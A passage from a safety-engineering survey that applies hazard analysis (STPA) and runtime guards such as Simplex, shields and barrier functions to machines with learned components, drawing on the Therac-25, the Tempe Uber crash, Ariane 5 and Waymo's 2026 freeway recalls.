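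| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps the beam on after the patient has received the prescribed dose | Too much |

An analyst can fill in the second row without reading any code. Three turntable positions and two levels of current give six combinations, and only two are correct. The analyst can then restate the row as a requirement that the computer must not start the beam unless the measured position of the turntable matches the beam current.

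The last step is to ask why the computer might violate this requirement. STPA looks for breakdowns, flawed algorithms, bad commands from other controllers, and errors in the process model, which is the controller's internal record of the state of what it controls. Both known software faults involved a wrong process model. At Tyler, the beam settings reflected a prescription that the operator had already corrected. At Yakima, a counter that had returned to zero wrongly indicated that the turntable needed no check. The operators also had a wrong model of the process. The screen showed little or no dose, and on that evidence it was reasonable to press the key to proceed. The analysis still covers broken parts, such as a turntable that jams after a correct command.

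This exercise is much easier for someone who knows how the accidents happened. Probably few analysts in 1983 would have found the race condition, but an analyst could have written down the requirement that the beam current match the turntable position without finding any fault.

### A learned component that feeds a braking controller

Suppose a learned component in a car turns camera images into a list of objects and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. A programmed controller brakes for any object in the car's path whose confidence is above 0.5. The hazard is again that the car does not keep a safe distance. The command "brake" can be unsafe in the same four ways as before: the car does not brake for a pedestrian, brakes hard when its path is clear and another car is close behind, brakes too late, or releases the brakes too soon.

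Up to this point it makes no difference that the perception component is a learned one. The new causes appear in the loss scenarios, because this component supplies the controller's process model, and people shaped its behaviour long before the drive. The following scenarios are invented, but typical:

| Source | Scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The people who label the images skip pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, so the model learns to ignore them | Labelling instructions state when a partly hidden person counts |
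| Training data | The data contain few trucks seen from the side, and the model misses one that crosses the road | Developers compare the data with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work |
| Confidence | The model reports a cyclist with a confidence of 0.45, and the controller discards the report | The controller slows the car for uncertain objects in its path |
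| Updates | A retrained model scores better on average but reports lower confidences, so the old threshold of 0.5 discards more real cyclists | Developers test the model and controller together before each release |

In the confidence scenario, the flaw is in the controller's rule. The model detected a possible cyclist and the controller applied the rule, so neither component malfunctioned. In the update scenario, the model and the controller could each pass every test when tested separately.

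To cover labels and training data, analysts need to include the developer in the control structure. The developer's decision to release an update is also a command, and it can come too early, such as before the tests are complete. *UniSTPA* extends STPA to data collection and training because analysts had mostly applied it to systems already in operation.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Leveson's work to argue that design choices in the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. One of his examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver assistance system, hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe derives two possible constraints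 from this. Either the vision system must detect such predictable situations, or the car must use it only where its errors cannot create a hazard. Higher average accuracy would not guarantee that either constraint is met.

He also gives four conditions that any controller must meet. It needs goals that include the safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. A person who supervises an AI system needs a model of the AI as well. In Florida, the car could not observe the truck, and the driver may not have known that.

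### Studies of learned components

The analysis is harder when a single learned model controls the system, because there is no separate perception stage or written rule to analyse. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, applied the method to a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to deliver packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Since they could not interpret individual motor commands, they divided the mission into phases and treated "obstacle avoidance" as the command. They considered it unsafe if the drone failed to avoid a nearby obstacle, took avoiding action when no obstacle was there, or acted too late or too weakly.

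They then looked for loss scenarios by experiment, flying the simulated drone past a single tree in increasing wind:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent. The flight paths showed that the drone usually failed because it corrected too weakly or too strongly. The easiest test, a single tree in still air, may have given the most useful result. The drone got past the tree on all 20 flights but broke the 0.25-metre limit on the way, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

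Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the controller was safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is generous, given that the drone broke their own safety constraint in still air. The sample was also small. A drone that failed one flight in ten would complete 20 in a row about 12 percent of the time. The researchers added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether the changes helped.

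*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a medical robot and focuses more on the people around it. The analysis covers missing or unclear feedback, operators' mistaken beliefs about how the robot behaves, and errors in procedures and instructions. The resulting requirements, such as a confirmation step or a time limit, are specific enough to test.

The evidence that STPA finds more than the older methods is weaker than its supporters suggest. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that fault trees, FMEA and similar methods found, and many others, at much lower cost. But they are leading developers of the method, and their handbook doesn't give the numbers and instead refers readers to workshop presentations. *UniSTPA* favours STPA in a table that compares the methods' features, not the results of separate teams using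 them on the same vehicle. Senczyszyn and colleagues did not try another method on their drone, and an ordinary test in windy conditions could have revealed the same weakness.

### Objections to STPA

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software with learned components, calls the method labour-intensive and says it needs experts. Supporters reply that a team can begin with the worst losses and benefit early. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects behind at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the claim that an earlier analysis would have prevented the incidents relies on hindsight. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes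 using language models for the repetitive parts of the work.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the braking example, an analyst will find the confidence scenario only if they think to ask what the controller does with uncertain objects. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for scenarios, partly because beginners get stuck at that step and partly so that reviewers can spot gaps. The method also tolerates some mistakes. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, the search for faulty feedback should still turn up the same problem. But no format can reveal a stakeholder or feedback path that everyone forgot to draw.

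Some engineers object that STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas accept this because they designed it as a worst-case method, and they suggest ranking the results by the seriousness of the losses. Ranking helps less when dozens of scenarios all end in a death and the budget covers only ten of them. Berger's *STPA Guide* describes optional extensions to the method and covers the risk priority number, which engineers usually calculate by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. This score can help set priorities, but it is not a probability.

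The most serious objection for learned components is that STPA cannot explain what happens inside the model. Senczyszyn and colleagues could link failures to wind but could not say why the network responded badly to it, and they acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases. *UniSTPA* tries to analyse the modules within a driving model, which may locate an error more precisely, but each module is still a trained network. A better reply is that many of the requirements do not depend on understanding the model. For example, a drone can be required to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles whatever the network computes, but something other than the network must then measure the distance and step in when it gets too small.

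## Replacing independent safety devices with software

The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, contained the same editing fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. Leveson and Turner describe how it appeared at a University of Chicago training centre that taught students on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class started, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about Tyler and looked for the fault on his own machine. Two months later he found that new students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. No patient was in danger, because separate circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on.

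Accident investigators rarely get such a clear comparison, though it covers only one of the two known faults. However, the circuits also hid the error. Fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and nobody suspected the software until patients had died elsewhere. Repeated activation of a protective device can reveal a fault only if someone investigates the cause.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer, so it left such circuits out rather than duplicate all the interlocks of the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those older machines had a computer added for convenience, but they could run without it and kept their standard interlocks. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were also leaving out hardware interlocks, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware.

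### The devices added in 1987

After the Hamilton overdose, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor, to check the turntable independently of the computer. That was in September 1985. The Canadian regulator asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL announced one only in February 1987, after the second Yakima overdose, as part of a set of three hardware devices:

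| Device | What it does |
|---|---|
| Single-pulse shutdown circuit | Stops the beam after one pulse above a fixed threshold, without using the software |
| Turntable potentiometer | Measures the exact position of the turntable and displays it to the operator |
| Turntable interlock circuit | Blocks the beam if the turntable is in the field-light position or between positions |

The Therac-25 already had a shut-off for strong pulses, but it acted only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. At Tyler, that was long enough to deliver a fatal dose. The new circuit would have limited the exposure to a single pulse. It would probably not have helped at Yakima, because it relied on the ion chambers and the field-light position had none. The turntable interlock covered that case. Even these simple devices needed checking. The FDA found that AECL's description of the interlock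 circuit reversed the high and low signals.

Varshney and Alemzadeh list four traditional engineering strategies for safety. Inherently safe design removes the hazard, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. Safety reserves make a part stronger than its expected load requires. A safe-fail device, such as a fuse or a dead man's switch, leaves the machine in a safe state when something goes wrong. Procedural safeguards include training, audits and warnings. The Therac-20's circuits were safe-fail devices, and AECL's instruction after the Hamilton accident to check the turntable by eye was a procedural safeguard.

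Varshney and Alemzadeh suggested a safe-fail equivalent for learned components called the reject option, in which the model gives no answer and a person decides instead. They pointed out that this only works when the person has enough time. Two years later, the operator of a self-driving test car had about one second to respond.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV converted by Uber into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software computed in the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

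| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
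| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the program discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the object's classification. Her positions over four seconds would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, but the program kept treating her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

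The program detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The program then withheld all emergency braking for one second, a step called action suppression, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert during that second, and she looked back at the road only about one second before impact. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits, and in that case the program was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

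The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Deceleration that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left. A rough calculation gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph even if the car had started to brake at once within those limits. Police determined that it could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on. The companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations,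 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Those figures come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster at that moment than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. But the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it, and that finding does not depend on the exact numbers. AECL had done the same with the Therac-25. Uber had better technical reasons than AECL, but the engineering problem behind them could be solved, since after the crash Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving.

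### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a general method for adding this kind of protection to a controller that nobody can fully verify. A simpler, trusted mechanism, the guard, supervises the controller during operation and can override it. In the best-known arrangement, the Simplex architecture, there are four parts:

1. An untrusted controller does the normal work. It may be a learned component.
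2. A trusted fallback controller does much less, but engineers can verify it.
3. A monitor measures the state of the machine.
4. A switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the actuators.

The switching rule depends on the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe, called the recoverable region. In every control cycle the guard runs a check like this:

```
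u = command from the untrusted controller
if the state after u would still be in the recoverable region:
    send u
else:
    send the fallback's command
```

If the machine starts inside the recoverable region, it stays there, because the guard passes a command only if the next state is recoverable, and the fallback by definition keeps the machine recoverable. A guard that intervened only once the machine was in danger would often be too late. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it suits neural networks. It does assume an accurate model of the machine, correct measurements and a guard that acts in time.

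Air forces already use a guard of this kind with human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter. The system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

A shield is a closely related guard that checks one action at a time. Suppose a robot works near a staircase, on a floor divided into squares. For each square and speed, engineers can calculate in advance which moves could leave the robot unable to avoid the stairs. If the learned controller chooses one of those moves, the shield replaces it with a permitted one, and the controller chooses again at the next step.

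For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h, calculated from the state of the machine, that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The guard allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Closer in, it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this condition satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so if it starts positive it never reaches zero.

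When a command u* breaks the condition, the guard makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

minimise |u − u*|² over all commands u with dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If a robot is moving toward a wall and h is the distance left before it gets too close, then dh/dt is minus its speed. With α equal to 1 per second, a robot with 0.5 metres left may move at no more than 0.5 m/s. The guard leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. For an arm with many joints, the computer solves the same kind of problem, called a quadratic program, in every control cycle. *VLSA* (2025) adds such a guard to robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

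Each approach has a drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a Simplex guard can allow only what engineers have certified, so it takes over unnecessarily if the certified region is much smaller than the true one. Filters that correct commands must solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and can chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). Jäger and colleagues reduce unnecessary takeovers by calculating the region during operation and choosing among several fallback controllers.

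### A braking guard

A robot that moves slowly can stop almost at once, but a car cannot, so its guard must take account of speed. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vτ during the delay τ before its brakes take hold. With a constant deceleration a, it then needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels a further v²/(2a). To stop before a stationary obstacle at distance d, it needs

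d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. The guard leaves the planner in control until the obstacle is 43 metres away, then brakes. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 60 metres, so a guard set for dry conditions would brake 17 metres too late.

An engineer can check this rule by hand, and it works with any planner. Its weakness is d, the distance to the nearest obstacle the perception software has reported. If an obstacle is present but the software reports nothing, there is no distance to compare with 43 metres. The guard then permits full speed until the car hits the obstacle, even though the formula is correct and the guard meets its specification.

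The Tempe car was moving at almost exactly 20 m/s, so it came within 43 metres of the woman a little over two seconds before impact. Uber's software then classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. A braking guard that relied on this prediction would have detected no obstacle in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 28 metres away. With the figures used above, the car would still have hit her at about 29 mph.

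### Guards that need learned perception

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat as the central difficulty with guards that some may need learned components themselves. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have an entirely conventional guard, because it needs only ordinary navigation equipment to tell whether it is about to leave. But a car's guard has to detect other road users, and nobody knows how to do that well without learned components.

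A conventional guard is still possible for a car, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it covers too little. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. A guard with learned perception could detect danger earlier and respond more gently, but it would have the same unverifiable weaknesses as the system it supervises. They assess several ways of combining the two:

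| Arrangement | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | Not assured |
| A guard that checks the planner's actions using the same perception | Not assured, because a perception error misleads both |
| Different perception systems that feed one shared picture of the world, with a guard on actions | Weakly assured |
| A conventional backup guard with its own sensing | Assured, if it covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
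| The two preceding arrangements together | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |

The argument for using diverse perception systems is that they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If two systems each failed independently once in 10,000 demands, both would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some scenes are hard for every system. If one demand in 100,000 is too hard for both systems, they fail together at least 1,000 times as often as the calculation predicts. Bloomfield and Rushby also see no practical way to show that the failures are independent. Their example of a hard case is a 2023 accident in San Francisco, probably unlike anything in any training set, in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a robotaxi.

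They therefore rely on defence in depth, modelled on nuclear power plants. A plant has a normal control system, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift from normal, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the others mainly reduce how often it has to act. In a car, the equivalents would be the learned driving system, a second learned system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If the driving system classified something ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstruction and stop the car violently. The safety-only learned system could have changed lanes some seconds earlier.

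They also propose dividing the car's operational design domain into much smaller ones, each with its own backup guard. Dense traffic might suit radar and emergency braking, while a highway might need cameras that look further ahead, with conventional image processing, and a guard that reduces speed. Another assured component would recognise the current conditions and select the guard.

The Tempe crash gives some support to this design. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the error came from classification and prediction, which a simple backup may not need. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could ignore what an object is and keep clear of a generous box around it. The Volvo simulation suggests that a conventional brake would have prevented the death or made it much less likely.

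The proposal is weaker as a general solution. The assurance argument depends entirely on the backup, so it covers only the hazards the backup can detect, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that emergency braking leaves many out. The backup is also most likely to act in scenes that the other layers have failed to handle, and those may be hard for it too. Ordinary driving tests provide little evidence of how it performs in such scenes. The component that selects a guard could also select the wrong one. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is fairly simple, but no experiment supports this conjecture. Their design is a good reason to keep a conventional backup, but it does not yet show that such a backup can be sufficient for a car driving freely in a city.

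### Tests on aircraft, robots and cars

The results so far are best where the guard does not need to recognise anything. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function guard on a modified F-16. A human pilot played the part of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The guard's fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The guard repeatedly predicted what would happen if the aircraft began that turn immediately, and took h to be the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then blended the two sets of commands:

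command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Here β is a positive constant that sets how close to the limit the fallback takes over. The value of λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the fallback has full control.

The guard completed all 14 test points. In the altitude test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. But the g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than in the guard's simplified model. Near the altitude floor, the guard intervened earlier than necessary, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and guard pushed in opposite directions. Singletary runs a company that develops such guards, so independent tests would be useful. The tests did not assess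 perception, since the limits were fixed numbers and the aircraft's instruments measured its position directly.

Robots in cluttered rooms face a harder problem, and guards prevent many of their collisions but not all. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a barrier function from a robot arm's own perception data while the arm worked. On a simulated benchmark, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1 to 91.2 percent, and the robot also completed more tasks. Almost one run in eleven still ended in a collision, although the method has a mathematical guarantee. Such a guarantee holds only when its assumptions do, including the assumption that the robot's map is accurate.

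*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports that a shielded robot had no collisions in 18 real runs, while 27.8 percent of runs without the shield had one. The shield intervened in only 7.8 percent of steps and did not reduce task completion, which was 61.1 percent either way. However, 18 runs is a small sample. A robot that collided in one run out of seven would still get through 18 runs without a collision about 6 percent of the time.

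The results for cars come from simulation and depend heavily on the type of conflict. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested a braking guard on collisions that a car could have avoided. When the vehicle in front braked, the guard missed only 75 of 140,292 cases, all of them slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. When something crossed the car's path, as at Tempe, the guard braked in 26,276 of 34,663 cases (76 percent), which is a poor result for the last line of defence.

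Braking in time also doesn't prove that the alarm was well chosen. In *Dual Stress* (2026), full braking from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. The paper states that it lacks a comparison with the same braking when there was no alarm. Without one, some of the benefit may come simply from driving more slowly.

### False alarms and ignored alarms

The guard that missed a quarter of the crossing conflicts also braked in 1.12 percent of the crossings where no collision was coming. At that rate, a car that met 20 such crossings a day would brake hard unnecessarily once every four or five days. This would put drivers behind it at risk, and its owner would want to switch the guard off.

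A common way to reduce false alarms is to act only when an alarm persists, but this delays the response. In *LSRE* (2025), it reduced false alarms in simulated normal driving from 8.29 to 0.98 percent of camera frames. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car whose monitor could intervene only after giving a warning in three consecutive updates. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. The Therac-25's original shut-off, which waited for three high readings, and Uber's one-second suppression also delayed action to avoid false alarms. The acceptable delay depends on how much harm the machine can do in the meantime, and for a radiation beam it was one pulse.

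Better information can reduce false alarms without a delay. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives a car's guard the lane positions computed by the learned system. The guard can then calculate that a falsely detected obstacle lies outside the car's lane, and in many cases it releases the throttle instead of braking hard. But the guard now partly depends on the system it checks, so engineers have to show that wrong lane information cannot make the guard miss a real obstacle.

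A correct alarm is useless if the guard lacks the authority to act on it. In another *AutoAgent0* simulation, a conventional guard called for braking when animals crossed the road. The car's software treated this as one of several proposals and scored the planner's own plan higher, so the car hit the animals. Volvo's engineers faced a version of this problem with a brake module that could not rank two commands, and Uber resolved it by giving priority to the untrusted controller.

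Some guards may not be worth having. *RESCUE* (2026) compared using monitors to interrupt robots with never intervening. For the robots with the strongest learned controllers, it found no monitor with a clearly lower cost than never intervening, even though many of the same monitors scored well on the usual measures of detection. After an alarm, a scripted recovery movement reduced the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13 compared with stopping and starting again. The result applies to the tasks and costs in that study, and a guard against rare deaths could be worthwhile even if it caused many needless stops.

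### When no fallback is safe

All of these methods need a fallback that is safe in the current situation, and one may not exist. For a robot arm, stopping is often enough. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes an arm that locks its joints when its monitor raises an alarm. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 runs with faults. Locking the joints means giving up the task, which is usually acceptable in a laboratory but might not be while the arm is supporting a patient.

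There may also be too little room to move the robot safely. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a guard steered a robot arm away from one obstacle and into another nearby. In other runs, the arm jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. A barrier function cannot help once every available command violates its condition. The guard has to intervene earlier, while a safe command still exists, so more of its interventions will look unnecessary.

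The F-16's fallback was a turn because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A car can stop, but in some places stopping is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents reported by the City of San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and a stationary car can block a fire engine without touching anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing guards deal mainly with collisions, road edges and single manoeuvres, and proposes one that also checks whether a command would make the rest of the journey impossible or lead into a restricted area. Such a guard can keep a car away from places where it should not stop, such as a railway crossing or a fire station's exit. It has to reject the route before the car gets there, because braking in those places is the wrong fallback.

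## Reusing software and models outside the conditions they were built for

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 had the same editing fault because they shared some code. In the early 1970s AECL and a French company, CGR, began building accelerators together. They added a small computer, the PDP-11, to two existing CGR machines, turning the Neptune into the Therac-6 and the Sagittaire into the Therac-20. CGR wrote the first software, and some Therac-6 routines were reused in the Therac-20. *Medical Devices* says that AECL's programmers then started the Therac-25 software from the Therac-6 package. AECL's quality assurance manager told a customer that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had developed independently from this common base. He apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 also contained Therac-20 routines, a fact that emerged only after the Tyler fault was found in the Therac-20.

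If the person responsible for quality did not know where the code came from, nobody at AECL was in a good position to question its assumptions. The older machines' good record reflected the software together with its interlocks, which had blown fuses in situations where the Therac-25 would injure a patient. Leveson concludes that rewriting a program to get a simple design may be safer than reusing one. New code introduces new mistakes, so this isn't a general argument against reuse. Years of operation are evidence about a program as long as the new machine places the same demands on it.

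### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began, and broke up with four scientific satellites on board. Nobody was hurt. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and motion. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 placed greater demands on it.

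One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number grew too large. The rest took less than a few seconds:

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which then shut itself down.
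2. The active unit ran identical software and failed in the same way 72 milliseconds later. It sent a diagnostic message to the main computer.
3. The main computer read the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
4. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, the boosters began to tear off, and the self-destruct system fired.

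The routine aligned the measuring unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The board supposed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The programmers identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They deliberately left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the specification lacked the figures that should have shown that this reasoning did not hold for Ariane 5.

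The same line of code was therefore safe on one rocket and destroyed another. Whether software is safe depends on the machine around it, the inputs it receives and the other protections in place. The shutdown rule also depended on context, because switching to a backup makes sense after a random hardware fault but is useless when both units contain the same design error.

### Distribution shift

With a learned component, the corresponding error is distribution shift. Its developers measure its performance on one mix of situations, and the machine then meets another. If r_k is the component's error rate in situation k, and q_k is the share of its work that situation makes up, its overall error rate is

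R = Σ q_k · r_k.

Suppose a perception model makes errors on 1 percent of ordinary scenes and 30 percent of construction scenes, and one in a thousand test scenes shows construction. The measured error rate is 1.03 percent. On a road where 5 percent of scenes show construction, the rate rises to 2.45 percent, although the model has not changed. A developer who knows the error rate for each type of scene can calculate the new overall rate. The problem is worse if the test data contain no construction scenes, because the developer then has no measured error rate for them and cannot calculate the overall rate.

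Ariane 5's software reported an error when a number was too large for its variable, but a neural network that receives an input unlike its training data returns an answer in the usual format without reporting an error.

Shift can occur even when a system stays in one place. Rueß and Burton describe many automated machines as working in an open context, an environment that no one can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Such an environment also changes. A robotaxi that never leaves its city will still encounter new kinds of scooter and new road layouts, so developers who keep using the same model are in effect reusing it under new conditions.

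### Writing down the operational design domain

Engineers address this problem by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work and keeping it within them. California's regulations define an operational design domain as the specific domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate", including its area, road types, speeds and weather. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the robotaxi company sent to the state's Public Utilities Commission, contains the domain that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The last column below is illustrative and does not come from the letter.

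| Condition | Waymo's approved domain | How a car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Roads | All types, including freeways, city streets and parking lots | Map |
| Speed | All speed limits | Map |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road | Forecasts, cameras, wheel slip |
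| Time | Day and night | None needed |

Some of these conditions are easy to monitor. Conventional software can compare a car's position with a map, but recognising ice on the road ahead probably requires learned perception, which may itself work badly in unusual weather. The company can also enforce limits remotely. Waymo's cars were liable to slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA. Every affected car had the change by 20 April 2026. The change keeps cars away from places where floods are likely, though it doesn't improve their ability to recognise a flood.

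A car outside its domain has to leave that situation safely. Waymo's letter states that its system is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping somewhere safe. When a trained driver is on board, the system also alerts the driver. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² after half a second needs about 155 metres to stop. If it recognises a lane closure only at the first cones, it is already inside the closure when it starts to brake.

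### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo began with city streets, where construction is common. Waymo (2023) described preparing its software for handheld signs, cones of many sizes and colours, and lane closures without proper signs. Waymo (2024) called freeways especially important for expansion and estimated that using them could make some trips in Phoenix 50 percent faster. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the cars used freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

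The trouble began in April and May, for which Waymo lists 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports the autumn figures from the later recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
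| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of 3,871 cars, and freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering closed freeway lanes |

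The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff help more. Less than five months later, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get round a police traffic break. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The bar applies to both testing and passenger service, and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

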